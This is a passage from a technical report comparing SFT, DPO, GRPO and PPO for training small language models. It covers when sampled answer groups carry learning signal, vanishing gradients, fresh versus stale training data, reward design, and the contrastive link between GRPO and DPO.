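The researchers repeated SFT and DPO with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters. This time SFT also improved play on new games, from 47.4 to 54.4, so its earlier failure to do so depended on the model. Both forms of DPO again scored lower than SFT alone. GRPO was too expensive to run on the larger model.

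## Why might a small model learn less from exploration?

A small model may learn less from exploration because it rarely writes an answer worth rewarding. The difficulty depends directly on how often the model succeeds at the task, which is affected by parameter count and other factors.

### When does a group of answers teach GRPO anything?

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model solves a certain problem with probability p. In a group of n independent answers, all are right with probability pⁿ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the group contains both kinds, and so has something to teach, is

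1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.196 and n = 4, this is 1 − 0.001 − 0.418, or about 58%. Here p is the share of GSM8K problems that Li's 0.5-billion-parameter model solved before training. The table shows the same calculation for Li's other models, only as an illustration.

| Model before training | p | Informative groups, n = 4 | Informative groups, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.196 | 58% | 97% |
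| 1.5 billion | 0.312 | 77% | over 99% |
| 3 billion, strict format | 0.107 | 36% | 84% |
| 3 billion, any format | 0.629 | 82% | over 99% |
| 7 billion | 0.758 | 67% | 99% |

Only 36% of the 3-billion-parameter model's groups are informative under the strict checker, because of how the model formats its answers. A checker that accepted the right number in any format would raise this to 82%.

The share of informative groups is highest, at 88% for groups of four, when the model solves half the problems. It falls when the model solves more or fewer than half, so the 7-billion-parameter model gets fewer informative groups from GSM8K than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports this problem in a small model that scored too well. After training on 2,000 worked examples, one version already earned nearly the maximum reward, and its groups no longer varied. Reinforcement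 learning had to start from a weaker version trained on 148 examples.

When a model rarely solves a problem, the share of groups it learns from is roughly n times p, where n is the number of attempts in a group and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With groups of four, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts learns from about 4% of its groups, and one that solves it once in a thousand learns from about 0.4%.

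These percentages are only a rough guide to Li's runs. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines the success probability separately for each prompt, and any variation in difficulty between prompts makes the true share of informative groups lower than the average suggests. For example, if a model always solved 19.6% of the problems and never solved the rest, none of its groups would be informative. Li also measured accuracy without random sampling, whereas GRPO samples its answers.

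The formula does not include parameter count. A larger model usually has a higher p on a hard task, but better preparation or an easier task can also raise a small model's p. If small models learn less because they rarely succeed, raising p should help them without adding parameters.

### Gradients vanish when rewards barely vary

The problem is not specific to GRPO or to right-or-wrong scoring. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient of the expected reward on a prompt satisfies

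size of gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the answers in tokens, γ measures how strongly the network's token scores respond to changes in its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over answers sampled from the model. When s is close to zero, the gradient must be too, even if the expected reward is far below the best possible. The same holds for PPO as long as the policy stays close to the one that produced the batch.

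In a toy model, a single number z determines the probability of the correct answer, p = σ(z). RL maximises the expected reward, p, whose gradient with respect to z is p(1 − p). SFT on the correct answer maximises log p, whose gradient is 1 − p. When p is 0.5, the gradients are 0.25 for RL and 0.5 for SFT. When p is 0.01 and the model has more to learn, they are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the SFT gradient is a hundred times larger.

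GRPO reduces the effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the toy model with very large groups, this makes the gradient √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.1 when p is 0.01. DPO behaves more like SFT because its initial weight on a pair doesn't depend on how unlikely the better answer is.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base, two older models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the untrained model earned a low reward with almost no variation. One of these, NarrativeQA, contains questions about a passage. The model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs were about equally bad.

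On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its reward during training was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for SFT. PPO mostly changed the rewards of prompts that already had some variation, while SFT also changed those of low-variation prompts. On a dataset of film reviews with few low-variation prompts, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods. Across the datasets, PPO did worse relative to SFT where these prompts were more common.

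Insufficient sampling could have produced the same pattern, because a rare good answer may never be sampled. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they changed the correct label, for some examples to one that the network gave little probability. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT learnt them quickly.

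The slowdown can be extreme. In a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning provably needs time at least proportional to 1/s², whereas SFT needs time at most proportional to log(1/s). When s is 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constant factors.

None of these experiments compared models of different sizes, so they don't establish that smaller models learn less from exploration. They show that sampling more answers won't always solve the problem, because even the exact gradient can be tiny.

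### Is there a size below which reinforcement learning fails?

The best-known report of a failure comes from TinyZero, an open-source project that uses reinforcement learning to teach models Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In their instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *TinyZero* page, the developers write that the base version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters "fails to learn reasoning". They also write that the single-processor setup works for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but that remark concerns the hardware, not learning.

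In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on Countdown with PPO, GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. All three versions beat the original model on four general benchmarks. Together, the two reports might suggest that training on Countdown starts to work somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

But Lian's model, unlike TinyZero's, had already learnt to follow instructions. In Li's experiments, GRPO improved an instruction-trained model of the same size and family on GSM8K. The task was also different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction training, but Li's result shows that a model of this size can learn from its own attempts.

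Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) report a more recent success below 1 billion parameters in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several linked facts. Exact-match accuracy across seven test sets rose from 9.2% before this training to 35.2% for the best trained model. Six of the test sets came from datasets they had not trained on. They cite an earlier study of models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, in which reinforcement learning alone was too unstable to start search behaviour and the models began to search only after learning from a larger teacher.

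The new result therefore changes where any threshold for this task lies, but it doesn't establish why. The model belongs to a newer generation, and no public source documents how its developers trained the small versions. Jayadas and colleagues also didn't compare reinforcement learning with SFT, so some of the gain may not require reinforcement learning.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can keep improving through very long training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 processor hours to train one on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. Its scores rose by about 15 points on mathematics, 14 on programming and 55 on logic puzzles. The model had already learnt from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which gave it a strong start. Part of the gain on puzzles came from correcting the format of its answers, since the original model used the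 wrong kind of brackets even for simple arithmetic puzzles.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on some groups of puzzles despite all this training. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest giving the model more examples before reinforcement learning begins. A threshold in model size can't explain why the same model learnt a great deal from exploration on some tasks and almost nothing on others.

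In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 on Countdown with the same PPO recipe. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

Before PPO, Qwen's answers showed four habits more often than Llama's: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of them before starting PPO, and it then matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholder text, Llama scored about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

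Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones. This complicates the account based on p, because a model's initial success rate doesn't determine how much it can learn. An attempt that includes checking and backtracking may fail, but later training can reinforce those habits when a similar attempt succeeds. The wrong examples came from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Llama received useful demonstrations even without correct answers.

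A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed these habits more often than the 3-billion-parameter one, although it still rarely backtracked. Further pretraining could also teach these habits without making the model larger. When the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for such habits, its later improvement matched Qwen's.

The earlier experiments at about 100 million parameters only partly fit this picture. More pretraining let the storytelling model benefit from PPO without being made larger. But the teacher-confidence reward failed to improve Padovani and colleagues' dialogue model even though the model learned what the reward measured, so a shortage of reward differences can't explain that failure.

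### Small models can give more varied answers

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, found more variety in the answers of smaller models, although one might expect a small model to explore poorly because its answers are repetitive. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in AIME 2024 from four Qwen3 base models. On average, 57.6% of the final answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model were distinct, compared with 47.6% from the 14-billion-parameter model, and the models in between followed the same order.

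Variety of this kind doesn't guarantee a useful group. Each problem has one correct answer, so a model that gives more distinct answers may just give more distinct wrong ones, and four different wrong answers all earn a reward of zero.

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is a better measure for this purpose. The larger models did better with one attempt, but the 4-billion-parameter model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one at about 32 attempts and the 14-billion-parameter one at about 200. Smaller models can therefore find correct solutions that larger ones miss, if they get enough attempts. Groups in the experiments with small models usually contain between 4 and 16 answers, fewer than the 32 or so attempts the 4-billion-parameter model needed to overtake a larger one.

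Xu and colleagues then used a small model to explore for a larger one. In the first half of training, a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model generated some of the answers in each group, and an 8-billion-parameter model learnt from the whole group. The larger model scored 23.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.0% after ordinary GRPO. When the researchers selected the small model's answers to be no more varied than the larger model's, the score was 14.7%. The 8.8-point gain over ordinary GRPO is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems, but a gain of 10.4 points on the following year's test makes chance a less likely explanation.

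This is good evidence that a small model's answers can be worth learning from, but it doesn't show that the small model itself learns well from them, because the researchers trained only the larger models. Xu and colleagues attribute the variety to the way developers distil small models from larger ones. That explanation may not apply to their own experiments, because they used base models, which normally come before the final stage of training where they say distillation happens.

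### Raising the success rate without a larger model

A low success rate sometimes has little to do with the model's ability. Jayadas and colleagues raised the untrained model's score 6.6-fold by replacing a long default prompt with a minimal one. Choosing the best of twelve variants raised it by a further factor of about 1.7. With the default prompt, GRPO would have started with far fewer correct answers, and a researcher might have concluded that the model was too small.

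A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. In a trial for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on reasoning in Greek, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about 90% of the answers. Unfinished answers received no reward for correctness, so training improved only the format of answers and the model's ability to finish them. Even if every finished answer had been right, p would have averaged 0.1, and at most 34% of groups of four would have contained both correct and incorrect answers.

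When the model can't do the task, a short round of SFT is the best-supported remedy. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues obtained a test reward of 0.116 with PPO alone and 0.544 with SFT followed by PPO. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not reliably raise the reward. After SFT on 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual training steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT.

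Not counting the gain from SFT itself, PPO added about 5 to 18 times as much reward after SFT as it did when it started from the pretrained model. A few examples had shown the model what kind of output the task required, and its answers now differed enough in reward for PPO to reinforce the better ones. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes groups of sampled answers that are all wrong as especially common when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning.

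Easier problems raise p, and giving the model part of the solution makes a hard problem easier. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and 36% of its groups of four are informative. If the prompt contains the first five steps, the probability rises to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and 78% of the groups are informative. But the model then practises only the last five steps, so training must later remove the help for the model to learn to solve such problems alone.

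Larger groups are another option. Lian found that groups of four gave better results than groups of two on Countdown, while groups of eight added little. The formula gives a similar pattern for problems that the model solves half the time, with 50% of groups of two being informative, 88% of groups of four and 99% of groups of eight. For much harder problems, it predicts that groups of eight would still bring a large benefit, but each extra answer takes more computation.

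Some researchers instead discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and replace them. *Scaling Up RL* found that this sped up improvement. Lian found no benefit with DAPO, and each training step took over 25% longer. Filtering concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, so it can't help a model with a problem it never solves.

### Partial credit and feedback on every token

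A finer reward can give different scores to answers that are all wrong. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards, using groups of five answers and three random seeds for each. The first gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second, token F1, gave partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Barack Hussein Obama" and the model answers "Barack Obama", both words in the answer are correct and it includes two of the three reference words, so token F1 is 0.8 while the exact-match reward is 0. The third used token F1 but gave at least 0.1 to any answer in the proper format.

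| Reward | Exact matches on the test sets, average of three seeds |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.2% |
| Exact match | 27.1% |
| Token F1 | 30.5% |
| Token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even though the table also measures exact matches. Early in training, the model matched the reference exactly in about 4.5 to 4.8% of its attempts. By the formula, only about 21% of groups of five would be informative at that rate, and the true figure would be lower if some examples were harder than others.

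Jayadas and colleagues did not record how often the rewards in a group were equal, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Their data also suggest a more specific cause. On questions requiring several facts, the model trained with the exact-match reward failed to finish 22.8% of its answers, compared with 12.7% for token F1 and 5.0% for the minimum reward. The exact-match reward gives zero to both unfinished answers and finished wrong ones, so training does less to reinforce finishing when the answer is unlikely to be right.

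The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The figures in the table come from the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps, chosen using the same test sets. One run with the sparse exact-match reward later recovered from 24.9% to 31.8%, so slower learning may explain part of the gap. The advantage also has no clear link with model size. The researchers cite an experiment at 7 billion parameters that also favoured token F1, and another at 3 billion and above in which token F1 did worse because the model stopped giving final answers.

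Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. In *Procedure without Judgment*, the task was to cite the smallest sufficient set of features, and a checker scored every answer without error. The first reward gave too much credit for including relevant features and too little for leaving out unnecessary ones. Over 25 training steps, the reward rose slightly while the share of answers that cited exactly the smallest set fell from 58% to 33%.

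Distillation provides much more detailed feedback than a right-or-wrong checker. Xu and colleagues describe how the developers of Qwen3 trained the smaller models to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities on text the smaller models had written. For a wrong solution of 500 tokens, a checker returns a single zero, while a teacher provides target probabilities at each of the 500 positions, including the one where the solution first went wrong. The student can therefore learn from a group in which every answer is wrong.

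This makes distillation attractive for small models, but the teacher provides knowledge that a checker doesn't have, as well as more feedback. Similarly, a preference pair can contain an answer from a much stronger model. If a small model learns more from distillation or preference pairs than from reinforcement learning, the reason may be more detailed feedback, better answers, or both. The comparison of rewards by Jayadas and colleagues avoids this problem because all three rewards used the same reference answers. In that comparison, finer feedback raised the average by about 3.5 percentage points.

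## Is it exploration or the form of the loss that separates the methods?

Both exploration and the form of the loss matter. In experiments that change one at a time, fresh answers improve training under several losses, and a loss that lowers the probability of bad answers usually works better than one that only raises the probability of good ones. PPO and GRPO combine fresh answers with a loss of this kind. DPO also lowers the probability of bad answers, and although it normally uses a fixed dataset, it can train on fresh answers with the same loss.

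### Three separate choices

A comparison of DPO with PPO usually changes several design choices at once: whether the answers are fixed or newly generated by the policy, whether the method learns from pairs or numerical scores, and whether it trains a separate reward model. The table sorts some common methods by the source of the answers and the kind of feedback.

| | Pairs of better and worse answers | Numerical scores |
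|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Offline DPO | Offline reward-weighted regression |
| Answers sampled during training | Online DPO | PPO, GRPO |

In online DPO, the policy generates two answers to a prompt, a scorer picks the better one, and the policy takes a step on the ordinary DPO loss for that pair. The updated policy then generates new answers. Reward-weighted regression resembles SFT, but it multiplies each answer's log-probability by exp(reward / β). With β = 1, an answer with a reward of 1 gets a weight of 2.72 and an answer with a reward of 0 gets a weight of 1, so the loss pushes up the probability of even the poor answer.

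Offline DPO needs no reward model, while online DPO usually relies on one to label every new pair. GRPO can do without one if a program checks the answers, so the use of a reward model doesn't follow the table's categories.

### Fresh answers help most when good answers are unlikely

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied the freshness of the answers and the form of the loss separately. In one set of tasks, the model had to learn to write answers of a certain length. The model trained against a learned reward model, but the researchers could measure its success exactly. In one of these tasks, shorter answers were always better, so the best answers were ones the reference model hardly ever wrote. In another, the target was the average length in the dataset, which the reference model already produced often.

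Each update used 64 answers, but the policy generated 64, 128, 192 or 256 answers before each round of updates. With 256, the last of the four updates used answers from a policy three updates old. More frequent sampling helped PPO learn faster when the target was short answers, but made almost no difference when the target was the average length. REINFORCE and an online version of reward-weighted regression followed the same pattern. On a more realistic preference task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, both methods also earned higher rewards when the answers came from a more recent policy.

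This finding is compatible with the evidence that small models learn little from exploration when good answers are rare. Here, answers of different lengths receive different rewards, so a model can start from its shorter attempts and gradually move towards very short ones. A checker that returns only right or wrong does not reward these intermediate steps. Exploration is therefore most useful when the best answers are unlikely at first but the model can reach them through gradual improvement.

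Tajwar and colleagues also tested the form of the loss by comparing offline DPO with SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs. DPO did much better at learning to write short answers, but the two methods performed similarly when the target was the average length. DPO also achieved higher rewards on preference data with both the 1.4-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

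The likely reason is DPO's negative gradient, the part of the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability. In a simplified task with ten-token answers, adding a negative gradient to a supervised loss largely closed its gap to IPO. The researchers argue that supervised losses spread probability over all the good answers in the data, whereas a negative gradient concentrates it on the answers that are already likely under the policy.

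Combining fresh answers with a negative gradient helped more than either did alone. When good answers were unlikely, online DPO beat offline DPO, PPO and online reward-weighted regression. Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO. Still, DPO's advantage over PPO in an experiment need not come from avoiding exploration, because online DPO explores too.

Model size may affect where the probability removed by the negative gradient goes. In the simplified task, IPO made the preferred answers more likely when there were few prompts relative to the network's capacity, and less likely when there were many. DPO lowered the preferred answers' probability in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and raised it in the 7-billion-parameter one. But the larger model was trained on a different dataset, whose answers differed more from each other, so this comparison can't isolate the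 effect of size.

### The same loss with fixed and fresh answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the answers. They used IPO to train T5-type models of 770 million parameters on four tasks, including summarising posts and giving helpful answers. An 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the "true" labels for an existing set of answer pairs. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy trained on its own new answers, labelled by a 770-million-parameter preference model that had been trained on the same pairs.

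Both methods therefore started from the same labels. The researchers measured each policy's win rate against a fixed policy on 2,048 prompts, with the 11-billion-parameter model as judge, and compared policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model in KL divergence. The online policies generally won more often at a given distance, and their best win rate was higher on all four tasks. The researchers tried many combinations of settings for offline training but only one for online training, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain the offline policies' lower scores.

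Next, they tested whether online training did better simply because it saw more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. On most tasks, this policy did little better than the ordinary offline one, although it had seen the same answers as the online policy. Slight shuffling did no harm. The answers apparently need to come from a policy close to the one being trained, though not necessarily the same version.

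Even pairs written by the final, successful online policy barely raised an offline policy above the SFT model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model it started from. This suggests that pairs written by a much stronger model may improve a small model less than their quality would lead us to expect, at least under a contrastive loss.

When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer in each pair, online training still beat offline training on two of the three tasks they compared, but the shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training itself. The order in which the model saw the answers therefore mattered with IPO but made little difference with SFT.

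Online and offline training also produced different abilities. When the researchers used the policies to pick the better of two answers from the dataset, the offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and the online ones slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Padovani and colleagues' dialogue test also uses given replies, so it could miss an improvement in what a PPO model writes.

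Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. Online training kept its lead, although the lead shrank slowly as the models grew. Online training also led with the 770-million-parameter model, so small size does not seem to favour offline training in general. But that model had already gone through SFT and could write reasonable answers, so the result is weak evidence about a model that rarely writes anything worth rewarding.

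### How old can the answers be?

In practice, "fresh" is a matter of degree. Generating answers and training on them require different software, so doing one after the other leaves some processors idle. Lambert adds that one unusually long answer can hold up a whole batch. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting the policy generate new answers while it trains on older ones, but the answers it trains on are then slightly out of date.

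Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much it matters whether a policy trains on new or old samples. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size, and evaluated the results with a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. Each run had 256 updates, and the policy generated enough summaries for N updates at a time. With N = 1, every update used new summaries. With N = 64, the policy generated summaries four times per run, and the last update in each round used summaries from a policy 63 updates old.

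PPO had the best results at N = 1 and did almost as well at N = 2, but its win rate fell as N increased further. Stale answers slowed PPO down, but its win rate at a given distance from the SFT model was about the same for every N. Another reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), also did worse with stale answers. Online DPO was the most robust to stale answers and the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64.

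Online DPO received two answers per prompt, while PPO and RLOO received one. To check whether the extra answer explained the difference, the researchers tried SFT on the better of two answers. SFT also deteriorated, so they suggest that DPO's tolerance comes from contrasting the two answers. The form of the loss thus affects both how much exploration a method needs and how much it learns from each answer.

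Stale answers harmed larger policies less. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the online DPO runs with policies of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, keeping the reward model at 410 million. With a 410-million-parameter policy, the runs with N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best results. At 2.8 billion, even the worst run, with N = 64, came close to the best results. A larger reward model did not help in the same way. The size comparison covered only online DPO, so it doesn't show whether stale answers also harm PPO less as the policy grows.

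The smallest policy's performance fell the most as the answers aged, which counts against the idea that offline methods suit small models better. Offline training uses a single batch of answers for the whole run, so the answers become as stale as they can. The smallest policy may therefore gain more from fresh data than larger ones do, provided it can already write answers of varying quality.

Training on slightly outdated answers saves time with almost no loss in performance. Asynchronous online DPO, using answers from the previous version of the model, matched the win rate of ordinary training at 2.8 billion parameters and ran about 25% faster. Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K 68% faster at the same accuracy.

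Later papers report better results from reinforcement learning on older answers. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers from a copy that was replaced only once every ten iterations, and found no loss of overall performance. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for older answers matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples.

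Very old answers can still make GRPO unstable. To correct for their age, reinforcement learning often weights an answer's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as PPO does for each token. If each token of a 500-token answer has become 1% more probable, the whole answer's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few answers with very large weights can dominate the update.

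Huang and colleagues track how evenly the weights are spread with the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). Ten answers with equal weights count as ten. If one has a weight of 100 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the ten count as only 1.2. They reduce the learning rate when this number falls and use a baseline that minimises the variance of the update. With these changes, training remained stable with answers up to 128 steps old. PPO's poor tolerance of old answers in the 410-million-parameter experiment may therefore reflect how that version handled them, not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

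Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, go further and interpret the group-based update itself as a method for learning from answers generated by other policies. They recommend limiting how far each update moves the policy and actively choosing the training data.

### Adding a bonus for exploration

Online DPO explores only through the policy's random sampling. If every pair contains only familiar kinds of answer, training can't show that an unfamiliar kind would be better. Some methods therefore add optimism. Among the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, they favour one under which a much better policy exists.

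For DPO, this takes a single extra term. The highest value that any policy can reach on the KL-penalised objective is β · log Z(x), and the earlier formula for the reward can be rearranged to

β · log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so one can set the reward of a typical reference answer to zero. The best value is then higher when the best policy makes that answer less likely. An optimistic version of the loss is

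DPO loss + α · log π_θ(y_ref | x)

where y_ref is an answer from the reference model and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the extra term moves probability away from ordinary answers, so the policy tries others. Some of these will be bad, as with likelihood displacement, but in online training the scorer gets to see them and the next updates can push them down. Self-exploring language models apply the same principle.

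A count-based bonus rewards novelty more directly. It adds, for example, c / √n to an answer's score, where n is the number of times the model has generated that answer. With c = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first attempt, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Long answers rarely recur word for word, so for a language model n has to be an estimate of how often it has generated similar answers.

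There is little evidence that such bonuses help small models. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) compared online DPO with an optimistic version, XPO, in a 7-billion-parameter model. A method that combined optimism with protection against wrong labels and a length penalty had the highest win rate, ahead of both. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with much smaller models, a bonus for varied outputs did not reliably improve PPO.

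A bonus also depends on a scorer that can judge unfamiliar answers. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers the preference model had learned from. A program that checks arithmetic doesn't have this problem, but it can't reward novelty that never leads to a right answer.

### With two samples, GRPO contrasts a right answer with a wrong one

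Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is itself a contrastive method with a close connection to DPO. The simplest case has two answers, one right and one wrong. Their rewards are 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Leaving aside clipping and any KL penalty, and treating each answer as a whole, the average update is

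½ · [ ∇ log π(right answer) − ∇ log π(wrong answer) ]

The DPO update has the same bracket, multiplied by β · σ(−margin) instead of ½. Both methods raise the probability of one answer and lower that of the other, so their updates for the same pair point in the same direction.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to larger groups. If m of K answers are right and n are wrong, each right answer has an advantage of √(n / m) and each wrong one has −√(m / n). The group's update is then

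(√(m · n) / K) · [ average ∇ log π(right answers) − average ∇ log π(wrong answers) ]

In the earlier group of four with one right answer, the factor in front is √3 / 4 = 0.433. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) likewise shows that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards contrasts every right answer in a group with every wrong one. Such rewards therefore contain no more information than a set of pairs. When rewards can take many values, GRPO also uses the size of the differences between them, while DPO uses only their order.

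Wu and colleagues tested the idea by reducing GRPO's groups from 16 answers to 2. Performance stayed about the same, although training used one eighth as many answers and took over 70% less time. So GRPO does not need a precise estimate of the average reward to work.

Other experiments, however, found benefits from larger groups. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the updates of a 4-billion-parameter model covered only about two independent directions whether groups had two, four or eight answers, as expected when updates contrast two averages. Larger groups still sped up learning on GSM8K because they gave a more accurate estimate of that contrast. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 answers in 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with groups of 32 learned most from a given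 number of problems, but smaller groups worked better when computation was limited.

Small groups are riskier for a weak model because they more often contain only wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two for problems that the model solves 30% to 70% of the time.

GRPO also gives less weight to hard problems when it uses pairs than when it uses very large groups. Over many pairs, the factor multiplying the contrast averages p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For very large groups, the factor is √(p(1 − p)). A problem with a 5% success rate therefore gets 19% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate when GRPO uses pairs, but 44% when groups are very large.

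### Which differences from offline DPO remain?

DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate its two answers, but GRPO applies the full contrast every time the policy produces one right and one wrong answer, however rarely that happens. DPO's weight also depends on the reference model, which GRPO needs only if it includes a KL penalty.

A more important difference appears when an update moves probability to a third answer that is even worse. Once that answer becomes common, GRPO is likely to sample it, and the checker then marks it wrong. Online DPO is also likely to sample it, but offline DPO never does. In this respect, online DPO is closer to GRPO than to offline DPO, although the two DPO methods use the same loss.

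On problems that the model can't solve, offline DPO has an advantage over online DPO with a right-or-wrong checker. The offline dataset can include right answers from other sources, while online DPO has only the model's own wrong answers, which the checker can't rank.

In Li's experiment at 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO and offline DPO both contrasted good answers with bad ones. GRPO's lead more plausibly came from using answers newly generated during training and more compute than from using numerical rewards instead of preference pairs. Running online DPO with the same checker and amount of compute as GRPO would test this directly.

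## Would the difference persist in a model of any size?

If either DPO or reinforcement learning were structurally better, the difference would appear in models of every size. In theory, the two methods perform equally well under ideal conditions. Real training departs from those conditions in several ways, most of which favour reinforcement learning, including one that matters more when the policy is small. There is therefore little theoretical reason to expect DPO to have a lasting structural advantage.

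### When the two methods reach the same policy

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with two-stage reinforcement learning, which first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and then trains the policy on its scores. They prove that the two methods reach the same policy if they use the same pairs, optimise perfectly and have matching policy and reward classes. A class is the set of all policies, or all reward functions, that a network can represent as its parameters vary. The classes match if the reward functions in one are exactly the implicit rewards of the policies in the other.

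Suppose answer A beats answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by 0.995, because σ(0.995) = 0.73. The best policy for those scores gives A a probability of 0.73. DPO's loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 0.995, which also gives A a probability of 0.73.

The reward model is trained only on the preference pairs, so its labels for new answers add no information about what people prefer. In principle, sampling and scoring new answers only adds steps to reach the same policy as preference optimisation. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods perform equally well when the reward and policy classes match, even if those classes are too limited to contain the true reward or the best policy.

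The theorem covers only reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO. When a program checks GRPO's new answers, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier, GRPO receives information that DPO's pairs do not contain. In the dialogue experiment, PPO's rewards did not come from the pairs, so the theorem does not predict a tie in either case.

### Answers that the pairs do not cover

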